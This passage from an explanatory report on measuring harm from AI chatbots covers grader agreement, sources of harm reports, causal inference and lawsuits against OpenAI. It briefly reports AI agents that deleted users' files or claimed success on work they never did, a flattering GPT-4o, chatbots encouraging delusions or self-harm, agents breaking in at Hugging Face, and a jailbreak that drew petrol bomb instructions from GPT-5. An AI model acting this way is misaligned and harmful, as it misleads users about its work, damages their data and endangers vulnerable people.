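| Grader A: mild | 60 | 8 | 2 |
| Grader A: serious | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Grader A: grave | 2 | 2 | 6 |

They agree on 76 reports, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.48. But kappa treats confusing mild with grave as no worse than confusing mild with serious. Weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale. The 20 disagreements of one step cost 1 each and the four disagreements of two steps cost 4 each, an average of 0.36 per report. Chance alone would give an average of 0.88, so

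weighted κ = 1 − 0.36/0.88 = 0.59.

The graders agreed fairly well, but the figure most likely to reach a headline, the number of grave reports, is still uncertain. Both graders called six reports grave, and at least one called 14 grave. A vendor could truthfully cite six and a critic 14, so the auditor should publish both figures and explain how the graders settled the eight reports that only one of them called grave.

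### Harms that users do not notice

Parents cannot complain about an alert they did not know they should have received, and a pupil who believes a wrong explanation has no reason to report it. Other harms develop too slowly for people to notice. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people, which can occur even when no message is overtly unsafe.

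*Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) argues that auditors should look for harm within each user's continuing interaction with a product. Auditors often use accounts with no history, although a chatbot with a memory behaves differently for each user. They also tend to assume that the same things hurt everyone in a demographic group and that a person's idea of harm never changes. Cha gives the example of a user who at first enjoys food suggestions based on their culture but later sees them as stereotyping.

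This is a good argument for asking users about harm repeatedly, but Cha deals only with "experiential" harms, which users can identify and report themselves, so the method would not catch harms that users don't notice, such as Tern's missed alerts. It also makes products harder to compare, because two pupils may react differently to the same reply. An auditor can record the user's account and the graders' judgement separately instead of combining them into one score. Cha also warns against leaving the product to learn what hurts each person, since members of minority groups might have to disclose more about themselves and explain more.

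An auditor can look for harms that users have not connected with the product by asking a random sample of users the same questions every month about sleep, schoolwork and time with friends. The survey would reach people who never complain, though a change in the answers would not prove that Tern was responsible.

### What each source captures

| Source | What it captures | How it is verified | What distorts it |
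|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer complaints | Problems people notice and hope someone will fix | A regulator may request records, but cannot investigate every complaint | Billing disputes are easier to describe than psychological harm |
| App reviews | Recent users' annoyances and praise | Hardly at all | Fake reviews, and vendors that ask only happy users to post |
| Social media | Unprompted accounts, often early ones | Rarely | Viral stories, repeated posts and an unrepresentative set of users |
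| Incident databases | Events that reached the news | Editors or software read the articles | Famous vendors get more coverage |
| Court filings | Detailed allegations, sometimes with chat logs | The other side can challenge them, if the case gets that far | Lawyers choose cases they might win, and settlements end the checking |
| Health records | Harm to people already in treatment | A clinician has met the patient | Staff may never ask about chatbots |

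One event can appear in all six sources. A parent might complain to a regulator, leave a one-star review, post on social media and then sue, which brings news coverage. The auditor should match reports by product, date and details, and count the people affected.

Publicity can make an old problem look new. Suppose Tern's missed alerts normally lead to ten complaints a month, but 60 arrive in the month after a television report. The auditor can sort them by the date of the missed alert instead of the date of the complaint. If 45 of the 60 describe alerts missed before the broadcast, most of the increase comes from people complaining about earlier failures, and the earlier monthly counts were too low.

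### Harms described on Reddit

Rowe and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, studied posts from 1,000 forums on the discussion site Reddit between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a Gemini model to search 5.7 million posts for descriptions of harm from AI. It flagged 575,000, which the researchers sorted into 12 categories and 47 subcategories. A post could have several labels. The most common was user frustration, on 45% of flagged posts, followed by inaccuracies (16%) and psychological distress (14%).

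The 575,000 flagged posts include many that do not describe an AI harm. Two researchers checked 50 of them and found that about 35 did, a precision of 70%. At that rate, roughly 170,000 of the flagged posts are false positives. The reported recall of 97% is also misleading, because the researchers checked equal numbers of flagged and unflagged posts, while in the whole collection unflagged posts outnumber flagged ones by about nine to one. Their figures imply that the model missed one harm among the 50 unflagged posts they checked. If it missed one in 50 across all unflagged posts, it missed about 100,000, and its recall was about 80%. With only 50 unflagged posts checked, recall could have been anywhere from 43% to 96%.

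Even people found the categories hard to apply. For each of 60 posts, two researchers judged whether all, some or none of the model's labels were correct. They agreed on only 71.7% of the posts.

The number of harm posts rose over the 18 months, but part of that rise may come from how the researchers chose the forums. They picked the 1,000 with the highest share of AI harm posts in May and June 2026, the last two months of the study. Forums chosen for their high share of harm posts at the end will tend to show growth, even if harm posts across Reddit are steady. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated.

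The study is much better at discovering kinds of harm than at measuring how common each one is. It found people grieving for AI companions that companies had discontinued, a harm that an expert list of AI risks had left out. It also found users whose AI agents had deleted files or reported success on work they had never done. Rowe and colleagues rightly offer the posts as early warnings rather than as measurements.

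### What an incident database counts

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that uses language models to find AI incidents in the news. It lists more than 17,000, according to Rowe and colleagues, while the AI Incident Database, which relies on people to submit reports, has just over 1,600. Both lists cover the same kind of event, so the tenfold difference reflects how they are compiled more than how much harm AI does.

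Some entries involve no injured person. OECD's *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* describes how a security firm got GPT-5 to write instructions for making a petrol bomb. The monitor's AI-generated explanation calls this an incident that "directly led to harm" and lists physical injury, but the entry doesn't mention anyone making the bomb.

Another OECD entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), treats a Danish study of medical records as an incident. According to the entry's explanation, chatbot use "directly led" to worse mental health and suicides, but the researchers wrote that their records were not evidence of a causal effect. The study identified 38 patients, yet the entry adds one incident to the total, the same as the petrol bomb. The OECD labels these texts as AI-generated and says they do not represent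 its official views, but anyone who downloads only the totals will not see that warning.

Academic lists can have the same fault. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* numbers its evidence as cases, but Case 21 is an expert commentary and Case 22 is a review of other research, so the highest case number is not the number of patients.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

One of the best-known error rates in AI comes from a court filing. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, in federal court in Minnesota over nH Predict, a program that estimates how much care older patients will need after leaving hospital. The families alleged that UnitedHealth used the program to cut off payment for nursing care, and that the program had a 90% error rate.

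That figure came from appeals. According to the complaint, more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Applied to 100,000 denials, these figures give:

| | Denials | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 200 | 180 |
| Not appealed | 99,800 | Unknown |

The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18%, if every unappealed denial was correct, to 99.98%, if every one was wrong. The 90% reversal rate can't narrow this range, because patients decided for themselves whether to appeal. Those with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high for denials as a whole. But some patients with equally strong cases may have been too ill or tired to appeal.

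A denial may also be reversed without the program having made an error, because the patient supplied new medical evidence or a staff member departed from the program's estimate. Appeals also exclude the estimates that led UnitedHealth to keep paying. An auditor could measure the rate of wrongful denials by having doctors review 400 denials chosen at random, with a margin of error of at most five percentage points. Measuring the program's accuracy would require a sample of all its estimates, including those for patients whose care UnitedHealth continued to cover.

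UnitedHealth replied that the lawsuit had no merit. It said it uses nH Predict as a guide to the care a patient may need, not to make coverage decisions, which it bases on the government's Medicare criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. That does not explain why so many appeals succeeded. In February 2025 a judge allowed the claims for breach of contract to continue and dismissed others, without ruling on the error rate. If the complaint's figures are right, they are a good reason to investigate UnitedHealth's denials, but they do not show that nine in ten were wrong.

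### Searching psychiatric records

Medical notes are better verified than most reports because a clinician has met the patient. Aarhus University's *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness* summarises the Danish study that the OECD's monitor lists. The researchers searched the records of 53,974 psychiatric patients in one Danish region, from September 2022 to June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings. Of 10.7 million notes, 181 matched, concerning 126 patients. Two assessors read these notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged that 38 patients' notes were compatible with harm from a chatbot, most often involving delusions (11 patients), suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five).

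Staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, so 38 out of 53,974, or 0.07%, is not a reliable estimate of the share of psychiatric patients harmed, though a vendor might present it as one. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of people used chatbots for their mental health. The surveys covered the general public or people who already used chatbots, so they may not apply to these patients. If even a quarter of the patients used chatbots this way, the notes mention chatbots for fewer than one in 100 of those users.

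The researchers say that their results cannot give a rate of harm. A critic who divided 38 by the 126 patients whose notes mention a chatbot would conclude that 30% of users came to harm. That figure is probably too high, because clinicians are more likely to write down a patient's use of ChatGPT when it seems to be part of the problem. The notes also describe 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as for company or to learn about their condition.

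Mentions of chatbots became more frequent during the study. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led it, thinks this partly reflects growing awareness among staff and that many cases still go unrecorded, according to Healthcare in Europe.

*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* reports a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States. "AI psychosis" is a media term, not a diagnosis, for delusions linked to chatbot use. The researchers searched records from December 2022 to April 2026 and found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. Three raters divided them as follows:

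| Rating | Patients |
|---|---|
| AI psychosis | 28 |
| Neutral use of AI | 17 |
| Delusions about AI, with no record of using a chatbot | 28 |

Counting keyword matches without reading them would have produced 73 cases instead of 28. Counting every patient with a delusion involving AI could have produced 56, although half of those patients may never have used a chatbot. People with psychosis have long had delusions about radio, television and other technology, so a delusion about AI is weak evidence that a product affected the patient.

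The raters also classified AI's role in the delusion as catalyst, amplifier, co-author or object, using categories that Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) describes. In 64% of the 28 cases, AI was mainly an amplifier, reinforcing distorted ideas the patient already had. A vendor that promised its chatbot would not encourage delusions could therefore be wrong even if the chatbot had never started one.

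About 61% of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, a higher share than in the other two groups. With so few patients, the interval runs from 42% to 76%. The researchers also point out that most cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. We would expect this majority even if GPT-4o had been no more harmful than earlier models, because about 56% of the search period came after the release, chatbot use was growing, and clinicians were starting to hear about AI psychosis.

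### The reporting odds ratio

Specialists in drug safety often have thousands of reports of side effects but no reliable count of who took each drug. One method they use is to check whether a harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product. Suppose a complaints database contains these reports, with invented counts:

| | Self-harm | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
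| Product A | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| Other products | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |

The reporting odds ratio divides the odds that a report about product A concerns self-harm by the same odds for the other products:

(30/970) / (100/19,900) = 6.2.

The confidence interval is calculated on a logarithmic scale. The standard error of the logarithm is

√(1/30 + 1/970 + 1/100 + 1/19,900) = 0.21,

so the 95% interval runs from 6.2 × e^(−1.96 × 0.21) to 6.2 × e^(1.96 × 0.21), or about 4.1 to 9.3. A common rule in drug safety is to treat a result as a signal, meaning a reason to investigate, if there are at least three reports and the lower end of the interval is above 1. Product A easily qualifies.

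The formula for the ratio doesn't include the number of users, so the ratio is not a rate among users. If product A had 10 million users and the others had 20 million between them, product A would have three reports of self-harm per million users and the others would have five, despite product A's ratio of 6.2. Even those figures would not be rates of harm, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported.

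The ratio can also change when the amount of harm stays the same. If product A's vendor fixes a billing fault and 500 of the 970 other complaints disappear, the ratio rises to 12.7. Conversely, terrible billing could hide a safety problem by adding complaints that lower the ratio. Publicity can also raise the ratio. If 20 of the 30 self-harm reports arrived just after news of a lawsuit, leaving them out reduces the ratio to 2.1, with an interval from 1.1 to 3.9.

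Checking many products and harms will produce some false signals by chance, as comparing many groups of users does. After finding a signal, the auditor should read the reports, remove duplicates and look for the same problem in a source that does not depend on people complaining, such as scripted tests or logs.

### What vendors must report in the EU

Outside auditors would depend less on complaints if vendors had to report harms themselves. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to report incidents that directly or indirectly lead to serious harm, such as death or serious damage to someone's health. A provider must tell the national authority as soon as it establishes that its system probably played a part, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The deadline is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption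 of critical infrastructure.

Article 73 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, the date many guides still give for the start of this duty, but in July the EU had postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and marking pupils' work, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duty therefore has little to apply to until December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market by the relevant date will mostly be exempt unless their providers significantly change them.

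Tern might count as high-risk if schools use it to assess pupils, but the high-risk list has no entry for companion chatbots or general assistants. If Tern did qualify, its vendor might have to report a missed alert that contributed to a teenager's serious injury. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 covers indirect harm, such as harm from a wrong medical analysis, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). Reports on some systems, including those whose provider also built the underlying model, will go to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority.

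Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". How severe an incident must be is less clear. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report about a security incident known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI did have to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but that similar future incidents may fall outside the rules.

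It will be hard to compare vendors using reports filed under either duty. A provider has to know about an incident before it can report it, so a company that monitors its product closely may file more reports than one that doesn't. The authorities must also protect confidential information, so an outside auditor may never see the reports.

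## Showing that the system caused the outcome

When someone uses a chatbot and later comes to harm, the chatbot may have caused the harm or made no difference. To find out which, an auditor has to estimate what would have happened to the same people without the product or with another version of it. Nobody can observe this counterfactual directly, but a randomised trial can estimate it using a control group. Auditors need other comparisons for harms too grave or too rare for a trial.

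The choice of counterfactual can change whether a system appears to prevent harm or cause it. Suppose 100 pupils a year would come to serious harm with no chatbot, 80 with the current version of Tern and 60 with the version it replaced. The vendor could claim that Tern prevents 20 cases a year and a critic could claim that the update causes 20, and both would be right.

### Confounding and reverse causation

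Confounding is a misleading association that arises because users and non-users already differed. In this invented example, Tern has no effect on anyone's health, but distressed pupils are more likely to use it heavily. The table shows how many pupils went to hospital after harming themselves.

| | Heavy users | Other pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Already distressed | 120 of 6,000 (2%) | 80 of 4,000 (2%) |
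| Not distressed | 18 of 18,000 (0.1%) | 72 of 72,000 (0.1%) |
| All | 138 of 24,000 (0.58%) | 152 of 76,000 (0.20%) |

Heavy users go to hospital 2.9 times as often as other pupils, although Tern harmed nobody. If the auditor compares distressed pupils only with other distressed pupils, the difference disappears. This works only if the auditor knows which pupils were distressed before they started using Tern. If Tern makes some pupils distressed, adjusting for distress measured later would remove part of Tern's harm from the estimate.

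Confounding can also make a vendor's system look more effective than it is. Parents who link their account to a teenager's may supervise the teenager more closely in other ways. Teenagers with linked accounts might then come to less harm even if Tern never sent an alert.

In reverse causation, the outcome leads to the use, as when lonely people turn to a companion chatbot. A one-time survey could then link chatbot use to loneliness even if the chatbot made people less lonely. Asking people how lonely they are before they first use the product, and several times afterwards, helps show whether the loneliness or the use came first.

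Harm can also have several causes at once. A pupil with depression might be bullied at school and then get a reply from Tern that encourages self-harm. If taking away any one of these would have prevented the injury, all three caused it, and it makes little sense to divide the blame into shares that add up to 100%. Proof that a user was already ill therefore doesn't show that the vendor's product made no difference.

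### Suicides among ChatGPT's users

In 2021, 8.9 people in every 100,000 worldwide died by suicide, according to World Health Organization (WHO) figures in Global Issues' *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (2025). At a rate of 9 per 100,000, about 72,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in October 2025 would die by suicide in a year, or nearly 1,400 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect. Many of them would have used it in their last days, and some would have mentioned their distress to it.

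If ChatGPT raised the rate by 1%, 720 more people would die each year. That would be a disaster, but it would be very hard to detect in the total because the rate normally changes by more than that each year. Pharmacally's *Every Life Matters* reports that the global rate fell by 35% between 2000 and 2021, or about 2% a year. Deaths among users therefore can't show whether ChatGPT has an effect.

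The baseline itself is uncertain, mainly because nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly who the users are. These are the expected deaths among 800 million people at different rates:

| Rate used | Per 100,000 a year | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Mediterranean | 4.0 | 32,000 |
| World | 8.9 | 71,200 |
| Europe | 10.1 | 80,800 |
| High-income countries | 11.8 | 94,400 |

Individual countries vary even more, from less than 1 to nearly 40 per 100,000. The world rate also includes young children, who almost never die by suicide and aren't allowed on ChatGPT. If a fifth of the world's people are under 13, the rate among everyone else is about 11 per 100,000, which raises the baseline to roughly 90,000. Teenagers have a lower rate than adults in most countries, so a product for teenagers needs its own baseline. Critics sometimes cite suicide's rank as the third leading cause of death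 among people aged 15 to 29, but it ranks that high partly because few people that age die of other causes.

Opposite effects can also cancel out in a total. If a chatbot led 2,000 people to their deaths and persuaded another 2,000 to get help in time, the total number of deaths would not change. An auditor who found no overall effect therefore could not assure any particular family that the product was harmless.

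### Natural experiments

Sometimes an event outside users' control changes who has a product. Researchers call this a natural experiment, and it can stand in for random assignment if the event was unrelated to users' health.

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o in February 2026 is one such event. Suppose an auditor had been surveying people who mostly used GPT-4o and people who mostly used other models. The first group's average sleep rises from 6.5 hours a night in January to 6.9 in March, and the second group's rises from 7.0 to 7.1. As with staggered introduction, the auditor subtracts the second group's change to estimate the effect of losing GPT-4o:

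(6.9 − 6.5) − (7.1 − 7.0) = 0.3 hours, or 18 minutes a night.

The calculation assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the withdrawal. The auditor can test this by repeating the calculation for an earlier period in which nothing happened, such as October to December. If the gap also closed by 18 minutes in that period, the withdrawal probably had no effect. The withdrawal can also cause harm itself, because some users grieve for a lost companion, so a rise in distress the following week would not prove that the model had been good for them.

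Outages are shorter and more frequent. If Tern keeps pupils awake, those who normally use it at night should fall asleep earlier on evenings when it is down. An outage of a few hours is too short to show slow harms such as dependence. Heavy use often causes outages, and Tern's use might peak the night before an exam, when pupils sleep badly anyway. A fault unrelated to demand, such as a severed cable, gives a fairer comparison.

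In 2023 ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority intervened. An auditor could compare Italy with similar countries over those weeks, but some Italians could still reach the service by disguising their location. If half the users did this, a comparison of whole countries would show only about half the true effect. For users who switched to a rival, the comparison would measure ChatGPT against that rival instead of against no chatbot.

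Rules with a cut-off can also help show causation. ChatGPT for Teens gives extra safeguards to someone a month short of their 18th birthday but not to someone a month past it. These two groups are otherwise nearly the same, so a sudden difference in outcomes at 18 would be good evidence that the safeguards matter. But people also go through other changes around 18, such as leaving school, so the auditor should check whether the same difference existed before the mode began in August 2026.

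### Comparing people with themselves

Another approach is to compare each person's use of the system just before they were harmed with their use on an ordinary day. For example, an auditor could study 200 pupils who went to hospital after harming themselves. With their consent, the auditor checks whether each one used Tern for more than two hours on the day before the injury, and on the same weekday a week earlier. Suppose 40 did so only on the day before the injury, 20 only on the earlier day, and 140 on both days or neither. Those 140 don't affect the estimate, so the odds of serious self-harm are about twice as high (40/20) after a day of heavy use, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 3.4.

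This removes every difference between people that stays constant over the week, such as sex, family history and long-term illness, but not things that change. A pupil who has just lost a friend may both use Tern all evening and harm themselves because of the loss. To check for this, the auditor can run the same comparison with something that should be harmless, such as listening to music. If heavy listening also doubles the odds, a bad week is a more likely explanation than the product.

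Researchers also look for a dose-response relationship, in which heavier use is associated with more harm. This association can mislead, because the most distressed people may use a chatbot the most. The evidence is stronger when the dose changes for a reason unrelated to the user. If Tern's vendor doubled the daily message limit for accounts whose number ends in an even digit, existing distress would be unlikely to explain a later difference in harm between those pupils and the rest. The absence of a dose-response relationship is little evidence that a system is harmless, because one dangerous reply could do more harm than months of conversations about homework.

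### The E-value

Auditors can rarely measure everything that might confound a comparison, but they can calculate how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain the result. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced the E-value for this purpose. It starts from the risk ratio (RR), which is the risk among users divided by the risk among others:

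E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

If heavy users of Tern are twice as likely to be treated in hospital for self-harm, the E-value is 2 + √2 ≈ 3.4. An unmeasured factor could fully explain the doubling if, after the study's adjustments, it were associated with both heavy use and hospital treatment by risk ratios of 3.4 each. If both associations were weaker, the factor could not fully explain the doubling.

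The two associations need not be equal. If one has a risk ratio of *a* and the other of *b*, the most they can inflate the result is

*ab* / (*a* + *b* − 1).

Suppose depression makes pupils four times as likely to go to hospital and is three times as common among heavy users. The formula gives 12/6 = 2, so depression alone could account for the whole doubling. Mental illness could plausibly be a confounder of that strength, so an E-value of 3.4 is less reassuring for a critic of Tern than it may sound. The same E-value would be much more convincing in a study that had already adjusted for depression.

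The auditor should make the same calculation for the end of the confidence interval closer to 1. If the interval runs from 1.2 to 3.3, that E-value is 1.7. The formula also works for apparent benefits if the ratio is inverted first. If the vendor reports that Tern's users have half the usual rate of harm, the E-value is again 3.4. According to *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, the formula can also be used with an odds ratio if fewer than 15% of people have the outcome.

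A statistically significant result can still be confounded. In one study VanderWeele and Ding cite, breastfed children had a 20% lower risk of leukaemia. The result was highly significant, but its E-value was only 1.8. In another study, formula-fed babies were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections. That result has an E-value of 7.2, so the link is more likely to be causal.

A high E-value doesn't rule out other errors, such as dropout or bad measurement. A low E-value means the evidence for causation is weak, but it doesn't show that the product is safe.

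### Causation in a single case

A family wants to know what happened to one person, which an average cannot fully answer. Group studies do provide a starting point. If a product multiplies a risk by RR and protects nobody, the share of cases among its users that would not otherwise have occurred is

(RR − 1) / RR.

If a system raises the risk of an outcome by 1%, it accounts for about 1% of the cases among its users, and if it doubles the risk, it accounts for 50%. Some US courts have treated a doubling as the point at which a product more likely than not caused a given person's illness. But evidence about a particular case may make causation much more or less likely than the average.

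Drug-safety reviewers have long faced this problem, and they grade individual cases with labels such as "certain", "probable", "possible" and "unlikely". One common tool, the Naranjo scale of 1981, gives points for the answers to ten questions. A total of 9 or more means that the drug definitely caused the reaction, 5 to 8 means probably, 1 to 4 possibly, and 0 or less doubtfully. Its main questions can be adapted to chatbots:

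| Question about a drug | Points | Equivalent for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Did the reaction begin after the patient took it? | Yes 2, no −1 | Did the delusion appear after the conversations began? |
| Did it ease when the patient stopped? | Yes 1 | Did the person improve after losing access? |
| Did it return when the patient started again? | Yes 2, no −1 | Did they relapse after going back? |
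| Could something else have caused it? | Yes −1, no 2 | Was there illness, drug use, bereavement or bullying? |

A hypothetical man becomes deluded after three weeks of nightly conversations, recovers when relatives take away his phone, and relapses when he gets it back. He had also started taking stimulants. His score is 2 + 1 + 2 − 1 = 4, or "possible". If reviewers could rule out the stimulants and every other explanation, it would be 7, or "probable". Nobody has shown that the scale works for chatbots, so the list of questions is more useful than the total. After a death, reviewers can't answer two of the four questions, which ask whether the person recovered when the conversations stopped and relapsed when they resumed.

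Reviewers of a chatbot case may have the full transcript, whereas reviewers of drug reactions almost never have a minute-by-minute record of what the drug did. The transcript can show whether the user or the chatbot first raised an idea, whether the chatbot supplied information the user then acted on, and whether it discouraged the user from telling anyone. But it leaves out almost everything else in the person's life, such as a quarrel at home or a conversation on another app.

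Excerpts can mislead because each side selects its own. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon whose family is suing OpenAI over his death. His father counted 32 uses of "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek idea of a good life) and "flourishing" in three of his sessions with ChatGPT. A reviewer would need to know how long the sessions were and who introduced the words. Mathias also wrote about "the flourishing mind" on the back of a painting. If the phrase came from ChatGPT, the painting would be evidence that he took its ideas into his life, but not that he would have lived without them.

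An auditor can also use a transcript for a limited test of whether a different version of the chatbot would have replied differently. The auditor gives both versions the conversation up to its critical point, 100 times each, and graders compare the replies. If the version in use encouraged self-harm in 70 of 100 replies and an available alternative did so in two, the vendor's choice of version clearly changed what the user was likely to read. What the user would have done after reading a different reply is still a matter of judgement.

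The same conversations could be strong evidence that a chatbot contributed to one outcome but weak evidence that it contributed to another. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), a state case centres on whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and a federal case on whether it contributed to his suicide.

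### How much proof is needed

The evidence an auditor needs depends on what it is for:

| Purpose | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|
| Warning users or starting an investigation | A credible possibility of serious harm |
| Proving deception | That a claim was likely to mislead people about something important to them |
| Winning damages for an injury | That the product contributed to this person's injury |
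| Stating that a product raises suicide rates | An average effect across its users |

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the main charge as making unfounded safety claims about harmful products. The states also object to the claim that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable", and to the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ OpenAI gave its app. The alleged harms include encouraging delusions, assisting suicide and giving dangerous medical advice. The states share lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical, so the eight suits should not count as eight independent findings.

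*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the suits rest on state consumer protection laws. A state bringing a deception case generally does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. It can rely on what OpenAI told parents, what parents understood, and how the product behaved. But the state may still have to prove causation, depending on how OpenAI worded the claim. "We alert parents" is false if alerts fail, whatever happens afterwards. "ChatGPT is safe for teenagers" could mean that its replies are safe, which scripted tests can check, or that using it will not hurt teenagers, which is much harder to disprove. A state can avoid part of this difficulty by arguing that OpenAI did not have enough evidence for the claim when it made it.

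OpenAI responded that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It also said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. These figures describe typical use, so OpenAI can't rebut allegations about a small number of very heavy users with them. If 2% of teenagers spent four hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent ten minutes, the average would still be under 15 minutes.

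Florida had sued in June over similar concerns. In November, California's attorney general also sued, accusing OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as public safety. The nuisance claim is likely to require evidence linking OpenAI's conduct to a danger, but the deception claims may not. No court seems to have ruled on the merits of any of these state suits by early December.

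### Raine v. OpenAI

The best-known injury case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), Adam began using ChatGPT in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, reports the family's allegation that ChatGPT later gave him information about a suicide method and offered to help him write a note. The family claims wrongful death, product liability and negligence, so it has to prove causation, which a state alleging deception does not.

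OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* quotes the company's argument that the full chat history supports its position, and that Adam had described recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used ChatGPT. If this is right, it is good evidence that ChatGPT did not start his suicidal thinking, but it does not show whether he would have survived without the chatbot's replies. California juries usually decide whether a product was a substantial factor in the harm, and it need not have been the only factor.

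OpenAI also stressed that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*. That matters, but chatbots sometimes recommend a helpline and give harmful content in the same conversation. A reviewer would want to know what else ChatGPT wrote between these recommendations, and whether it made them less often over the months. The public cannot check this because OpenAI filed the complete transcripts under seal.

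OpenAI also argues that Adam broke the terms of use, which require parental consent for users under 18 and prohibit queries about self-harm. Futurism quotes OpenAI as blaming his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". This argument concerns who is responsible more than what caused the death. It also fits poorly with the 100 recommendations, because OpenAI must have foreseen such conversations to train ChatGPT to respond to them. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else".

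OpenAI's Section 230 defence could end the case before a jury considers causation. This US law protects online services from liability for content that other people provide, but whether it covers text that a chatbot generates is unsettled. In a separate suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

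In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The California Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists Raine among them. By July there were about two dozen cases, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number at 33 by 1 December. There seems to be no ruling yet on whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death, and no trial date is publicly known.

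Coordinating the cases lets the families share evidence about OpenAI's design decisions, which could help prove that ChatGPT was defective. Each family will still need evidence about its own relative. As with other reports of harm, the growing number of cases doesn't measure the size of any effect.

### The EU's new liability rules

Injured people in Europe will soon find it easier to prove such a case. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026, and member states must put it into national law by then. The directive counts software as a product, so it can apply to chatbots. People can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised damage to mental health, and some damage to property and data. Someone who only lost money by following a chatbot's tax advice would need to use other laws.

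A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the vendor presented the product, so the vendor's safety claims can raise the standard the product has to meet. They must also consider foreseeable use, the intended users' needs and, for a product whose very purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to prevent it. The last factor clearly applies to a camera sold to detect falls. It might also apply to Tern's alerts if a court treated them separately from the homework chatbot.

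The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive helps in two ways. First, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. The company can ask for the claimant's evidence too, which might include the rest of a teenager's chat history.

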